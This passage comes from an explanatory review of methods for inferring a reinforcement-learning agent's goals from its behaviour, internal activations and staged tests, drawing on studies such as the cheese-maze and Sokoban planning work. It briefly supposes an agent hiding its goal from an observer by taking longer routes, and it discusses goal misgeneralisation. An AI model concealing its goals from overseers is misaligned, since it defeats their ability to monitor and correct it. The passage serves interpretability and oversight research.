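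This is why observations in several environments can narrow down the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity for maximum-entropy agents. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that demonstrations in two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves the agent's behaviour the same in both.

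An observer may not need to determine the reward this precisely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that sufficiently different environments can guarantee correct behaviour in a new environment even when the reward is still partly unknown.

The choice of environments affects how much data this takes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in every available environment. Their program then repeatedly picks the environment where more demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for behaviour elsewhere. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Some parts of the reward remain unknown however many demonstrations are collected.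 For example, if the agent can't reach a square in any available environment, its movements give no evidence about the reward there.

These results also depend on a good model of how the agent chooses. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards* constructs an example with two environments that satisfy the exact condition, yet both experts are approximately optimal for the opposite of their real reward. An observer who accepts approximate optimality could therefore infer the opposite reward, which leads to poor behaviour in a new environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the rewards that fit the data may not include the true one.

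### Goals and mistakes

Testing an agent in new environments cannot resolve every ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that we generally cannot infer both an agent's reward and how it turns that reward into actions from its behaviour alone. The table gives four explanations for why an agent might always take a shortest route to A.

| How the agent chooses | What its reward is |
|---|---|
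| It takes the best step | −1 for each step until it reaches A |
| It takes the worst step | +1 for each step until it reaches A |
| It takes the best step | 0 for each step towards A, −1 for any other |
| It follows a fixed rule that leads to A | Anything at all |

Moving the pad distinguished two goals because the agent would take different steps under each. But different explanations can be built that all match the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, so even an observer who knew its whole policy could not choose between them without a further assumption.

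Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to recover what the agent really prefers, which is also how Schwarzer and colleagues summarise Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. A description of how the agent really chooses, together with its real reward, fully specifies its behaviour. An explanation of the fourth kind can use that specification as its fixed rule, so it is never much more complicated than the truth.

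Fairly modest assumptions can rule out the strange explanations. If the agent takes good steps more often than bad ones, the second row is wrong. If its reward depends on where it is rather than on which step it takes, the third row is wrong. If a different reward would have led it somewhere else, the fourth row is wrong. The agent's movements don't establish any of these assumptions, but its training gives an observer some grounds for them, because it adjusted the policy towards actions that earned reward.

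Knowing a small part of the reward can also help. Schwarzer and colleagues mention that Milliken and Hollinger used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate people's driving expertise. An observer could reason similarly about CoinRun. Dying ends the run, so avoiding monsters helps the agent whether it is going for the coin or the right-hand end. If it avoids monsters skilfully and then runs past a coin within easy reach, clumsiness probably isn't the reason. The agent may still have failed to recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place.

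### Whether the agent has a goal at all

So far, the observer has assumed that some goal explains the movements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. The observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and imagines an environment the system could believe it is in and an event that counts as success. Together, the environment and the event are a permissible interpretation if the system's behaviour gives it the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once.

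Every system's behaviour is optimal under at least one interpretation, though that interpretation may be trivial. For instance, any behaviour is optimal if success never depends on what the system does. For any deterministic system, the observer can also find an interpretation that only its exact behaviour satisfies, by imagining an environment in which any other action immediately makes success impossible. An agent that walks west forever, for example, can be interpreted as perfectly pursuing the goal of walking west forever.

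McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. Their framework can identify which interpretations are consistent, but not yet which are more natural or useful. The researchers suspect that limits on memory and computation may provide a way to rank them.

Their interpretations combine goals with beliefs, which adds another possibility to the pad example. If the pad has moved to B and the agent still goes to A, its goal may be the north-east spot, or its goal may be the pad, which it believes is still at A. The movements to A fit both explanations, at least until the agent arrives and finds no pad there.

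An observer can get a more useful answer by comparing goals with a limited set of alternatives. For the CoinRun paper, the researchers tested a method by Orseau and colleagues that compares "agents" with "devices". An agent in this sense heads for some square on the map, with occasional random steps. A device follows a fixed rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it, such as a wall or an empty square. The method averages the probability of the observed movements over all possible goals and over all possible devices, then compares the two averages.

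The researchers tested the method on artificial walks in a 20-by-20 grid, designed to imitate different kinds of trained agent. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a walk came from an agent when the walk led efficiently to the goal's old position, and the same probability for walks to its new position. When the walker moved at random until it happened to meet a route it had memorised, the probability was 0.07. The method therefore distinguished an agent with the wrong goal from one that had lost its way. The researchers acknowledge that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

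The answer also depends on what the devices can do. Suppose a device on the two-goal grid can store a table with a separate step for every square, and that all such tables are equally likely at first. Suppose also that there are 100 possible goals, and that an agent makes no mistakes and chooses evenly between equally good steps. The observer sees a walk to A that goes three steps north and then six east. The walk's probability is about 1 in 800 when averaged over the goals and 1 in 262,144 when averaged over the tables, so a goal is the better explanation.

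If the agent repeats the same walk, any table that fitted the first walk predicts the repeat with certainty, whereas an agent heading for A would have only a 1 in 8 chance of taking those steps again. After four identical walks, the tables explain the agent's behaviour better than the goal does. An agent with a strong habit can therefore look less goal-directed the more often an observer watches it start from the same square. Starting it from new squares would favour the goal again, because the tables predict its moves there no better than chance.

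## What do an agent's internal activations or staged tests add to its movements?

An observer who can only watch has to wait until the agent does something revealing. The observer can look for signs of a goal before the agent moves if they have access to its network, and if they control the environment, they can start the agent in a place where different goals would lead to different steps.

### Predicting the next five moves

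Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's internal workings help to predict its behaviour. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They trained four agents of three types:

- MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly. Before each move, they try out sequences of actions in a learned model of the game.
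- DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans. For example, it does better when it has more time to compute.
- IMPALA has no model and shows no sign of planning.

A separate network then learned to predict each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The network was right about MuZero 40% of the time when given only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when also given the route MuZero had examined most often while planning. If the errors at each step were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. MuZero may still depart from the planned route because it searches again before every move.

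DRC and IMPALA have no explicit plan to read, so the predictor received their activations, the numbers that a network's units produce. These helped less than explicit plans did. The paper calls the gain moderate for both agents, but the slides by Chung and colleagues call it minimal for IMPALA.

The researchers also coloured a random empty tile blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. MuZero's and Thinker's plans helped with this too, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not. The tile had no effect on the reward, so these networks had probably learned to ignore it. An observer may therefore be unable to predict a side effect from an agent's activations if the reward doesn't depend on it.

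The alternative was to run the agent in a simulation. Chung and colleagues trained a model of the game, let DRC and IMPALA play five moves in it, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model was almost exact. The researchers then made accurate modelling harder by using a smaller model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the agent up to one step away from its true position. Under these conditions, action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. A plan can still be useful when it is slightly wrong about the future, but an agent in a faulty simulation may face situations it never met in training and behave differently. For the blue tile, neither approach was consistently better.

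This comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the agent, because the researchers read plans only from MuZero and Thinker and ran simulations only for DRC and IMPALA.

An observer can also predict an agent's actions without knowing its goal. On the two-goal grid, if the observer reads the first five steps of a plan and all five go east, it can predict the next five actions perfectly, but the posterior stays at 0.5. To identify the goal, the observer would have to read the plan as far as the turn at (6,0).

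### Reading a destination from hidden layers

Activations may contain information about a goal even when an agent has no explicit plan. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) describes a task in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent received its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but no information about where the others were going.

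The researchers looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of activations. Each probe used one agent's activations to predict which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the run. Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 55% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy rose during the 25-step run but was better than chance even at the first step. The activations may simply have encoded which landmark was closest to each agent.

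Probes on the raw observations did little better than chance, but the observations must contain the same information, because the network computes its activations from them. A linear probe can't work out distances, but a person watching the agents could easily see which landmark each one was near. The result shows that the hidden layer makes the information easier to extract, not that it contains more than a capable observer could learn from the movements. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses probes to study what a driving policy predicts about surrounding vehicles.

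A probe also can't show that the agent uses the information. A network trained on the two-goal grid might encode B's position because B is part of the picture, even if the agent always goes to A. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this distinction for networks that predict moves in a board game. Probes can recover the board state from the activations, and similar probes fail on a network with random weights, so training must have produced the structure they detect. To show that the network relies on that structure, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predicted moves change accordingly.

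Even a nearly perfect probe may add little. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies language-model agents that must either ask a clarifying question or act. Probes predicted this choice with an AUC of about 1.0, meaning they almost always scored a case of asking higher than a case of acting. But a simple classifier that used only the content of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99 on one family of models.

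### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent from earlier research on goal misgeneralisation. In training, the agent got a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

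The researchers concentrated on mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 such mazes. A statistical model based on three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. One of these distances, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps the agent would have to take. The routes therefore suggested two goals, with the agent more likely to pursue the cheese when it was close by on the screen.

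The researchers then examined a layer of the network with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether the agent used them, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If it was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information. An unchanged action is only weak evidence against this, because the same turn may also lead toward the new position.

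Changing a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps along the direct path. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without straying only about 3% of the time. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

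Both the routes and the edits indicate that the position of the cheese guides the agent, more in some mazes than in others. The edits also produced results that the routes would not have suggested. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding that difference had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The agent's attraction to either place is evidently not a simple quantity that an observer can raise or lower at will.

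### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a DRC agent playing Sokoban. They trained one set of linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. A second set predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction. Both sets did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

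These routes changed while the agent was computing. In some levels, they grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the agent's plan for a box switched from one target to another. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 runs. The plans they decoded became more accurate during those steps, when an observer of its movements would have learned nothing.

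To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They altered the agent's activations to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point the agent towards the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with random changes of similar size.

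| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random change | Route of a box | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes also moved the agent off its short route fairly often, and their success varied widely, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the network. The remaining gap is large, especially in the last layer. The researchers let the agent play each level to the end, which matters because one changed action affects everything that follows. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about games between several agents, where changing one decision without replaying the rest may miss the larger consequence.

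Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. In certain channels, a high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box there in that channel's direction. The connections between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

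*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) extends this approach to a language model that navigates a grid. The researchers used probes to decode a "cognitive map" from the model's activations, which shows where the model represents the objects around it. They then checked whether the model's actions made sense on that map, even if the map was wrong. If an agent still goes to A after the charging pad has moved to B, a decoded map could help the observer tell whether the agent is mistaken about the pad's location or has a different goal. The observer would still need to show that the agent uses the map.

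### What Q-values leave out

Q-values are also internal to an agent that learned by Q-learning, but an observer can learn less from them than from a plan. An agent on the two-goal grid can finish at either A or B. The value of the start is −9 whichever one it is heading for, and its first steps north and south both have a Q-value of −9. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) uses an example with the same structure to prove that nobody can, in general, recover an agent's intended outcome from its Q-values after training. In that example, two first actions lead to different states, but the best total reward is 2 either way, so an observer can't tell from the value which future it stands for.

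An observer with the full table of Q-values and a map could still follow the best action from each square and see where the agent ends up, apart from ties. This shows what the agent will do now, but Yau and colleagues want to know which future states its Q-values were based on, and those can differ from the states it will reach. They trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past hands, and it stopped taking cards too early. Replaying its decisions with a normal deck would not reveal that its Q-values were based on an exaggerated chance of going over 21.

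Their solution is to record more during training. Alongside the Q-values, the program keeps a belief map for every state and action, which estimates how often the agent will later visit each state and take each action there. After each step from state s to state s′, it updates the map M:

M(s, a) ← M(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ M(s′, a′) − M(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state. The term 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state and action. The update is ordinary Q-learning with a visit in place of the reward, so multiplying the expected visits to each state and action by the reward there and summing gives the Q-value.

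On the grid, the map for a walk of three steps north and six east contains nine visits. Each visit gives a reward of −1, so the total is −9. The map for three steps south and six east also gives −9, but it contains different squares and ends at B.

The match is exact if the program stores everything in tables and both start at zero, but only approximate for neural networks. The tables also soon become very large. A 49-by-49 grid with four actions has 9,604 state-action pairs, and a map of all of them for each pair would need about 92 million entries. Nobody can add the record to an agent after training, so the method can't help an outsider who meets the agent later.

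Yau and colleagues say their proof rules out all explanations of this kind after training. But the proof concerns Q-values, so it does not rule out decoding a plan from a network whose activations contain more than a Q-value, as Bush and colleagues did.

### Intentions from recorded behaviour

A policy graph can be built without access to the agent's neural network. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) record many runs, simplify each state into a short description, and count how often each action and each change of state follows each description. A person then proposes a "desire", which is an action in a certain kind of state, such as delivering soup at the serving counter. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire is the probability, estimated from the counts, that the agent will do so from its current state.

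They tested this on agents that cook soup in pairs in the game Overcooked. In one state, an agent held a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. Its intention to serve was 0.505, and picking up the soup raised it by 0.08. The value was low because the agent often left the serving to its partner.

The user sets a threshold above which a probability counts as an intention. A low threshold explains more of the agent's behaviour, but the attributed intentions are fulfilled less often. In this state, the agent counts as intending to serve at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

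This definition makes intentions easy to check against the recorded runs, but it counts anything the agent is likely to do as an intention. If an agent on the two-goal grid always takes its six east steps first, then from (0,0) its intention to step east from (5,0) is 1, although it is only passing through. The probability also depends on circumstances. In another kitchen, one agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. The graph showed no intentions during these waits, even if the agent was waiting to cook.

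A policy graph also lacks information about actions and changes of state that the recordings don't contain. If every recorded run has the pad at A, the graph doesn't show what happens with the pad at B. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that someone with access to the environment could deliberately explore what is missing.

### Choosing where to start the agent

An observer who can stage a test should choose one whose result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about the goal. Entropy, the measure used earlier for hiding, is −Σ p log₂ p over the candidate goals. The expected information from a test is

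expected gain = H(G) − Σ P(o) H(G | o)

H(G) is the entropy of the observer's current beliefs, o runs over the possible results, and H(G | o) is the entropy after seeing result o. The observer can work all this out before running the test.

On the two-goal grid with equal priors, the entropy of the goal, H(G), is 1 bit. A first step east from (0,0) gives no information about the goal. If the agent starts at (6,0) instead, its only good step is north if the goal is A and south if the goal is B. With β = 1, a step north raises the posterior for A from 0.5 to 0.88 and lowers the entropy to 0.53 bits, a gain of about 0.47 bits.

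The expected gain is lower because the agent might step sideways by mistake. Under the full softmax policy, it does this at (6,0) about 19% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.38 bits.

| β | Expected gain from (0,0) | Expected gain from (6,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 bits | 0.004 bits |
| 1 | 0.24 bits | 0.38 bits |
| 3 | 0.49 bits | 0.97 bits |

With a careful agent, the better start doubles the information. With an agent that moves almost at random, it makes hardly any difference.

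Starting at (6,0) has another advantage that the table doesn't show. The figures for (0,0) assume that the agent chooses evenly between its two good first steps. If it habitually goes east first, the expected gain from starting at (0,0) is close to zero. At (6,0) the agent has only one good first step, so a habit like this doesn't affect the result. Every shortest route from (6,0) also begins with a revealing step, so an agent that wants to hide its goal has to take a longer route.

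Squares where the agent's choice matters most are not necessarily the best places for a test. *Unveiling Decision Intention for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a polarization index, the average Q-difference of all the actions in a state. For either goal, the index is 1 at (0,0) and 1.5 at (6,0). It would also be high in a corridor where a step east is the only way to reach either goal, but that step would not help the observer tell which goal the agent has.

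Repeating a test can add less evidence than the formula suggests. An observer with β = 1 would raise the posterior for A to 0.98 after two runs from (6,0) that both begin with a step north. But if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, the second run was certain to match the first and adds no evidence. Starting the second run at (6,1) or (6,-1) would be more useful.

### What a new situation can show

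The same formula applies to learned goals. The observer from the previous section is 90% sure that the agent learned to reach the pad and not the north-east spot. If the observer moves the pad to B and starts the agent at (6,0), the expected gain with β = 1 is 0.15 bits. A particular result can still leave the observer less certain. A step north lowers the 90% to 55% and raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.99 bits. That result is still useful, because the earlier confidence may have been misplaced.

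The landmark study includes a staged test of this kind. During training, each of the three agents had developed a favourite landmark. While they worked together, this looked much like an ability to find whichever landmark was free. The test paired one trained agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks. In one example, three agents that had trained together covered all the landmarks in 48% of runs. With the simple agents, that figure fell when the only free landmark was the trained agent's least favourite, and rose when it was the favourite.

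The new partners were unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. An observer of the grid agent can run a similar control by first starting it at (6,0) with the pad still at A, where both hypotheses predict a step north. If the agent wanders instead, it may never have learned to act from that square, and its movements with the pad at B would be weak evidence about its goal.

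Even a clear result only helps the observer choose among the goals they considered. If the pad is at B and the agent goes north from (6,0), it may be heading for the north-east spot, avoiding the pad, or going north whatever is there. Starting it at (6,5), two squares beyond A, would help, because an agent bound for A should turn south. Further tests can narrow the list, but they can't separate explanations that predict the same behaviour everywhere, such as the combinations of goals and mistakes in the previous section.

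A result from one situation may also not carry over to another, even for the same agent. An observer who tested the maze agent in a single maze would most likely have seen it go to the cheese, and might have concluded that it had learned the intended goal. It took thousands of mazes to show that the agent's choice depended on how far away the cheese was.
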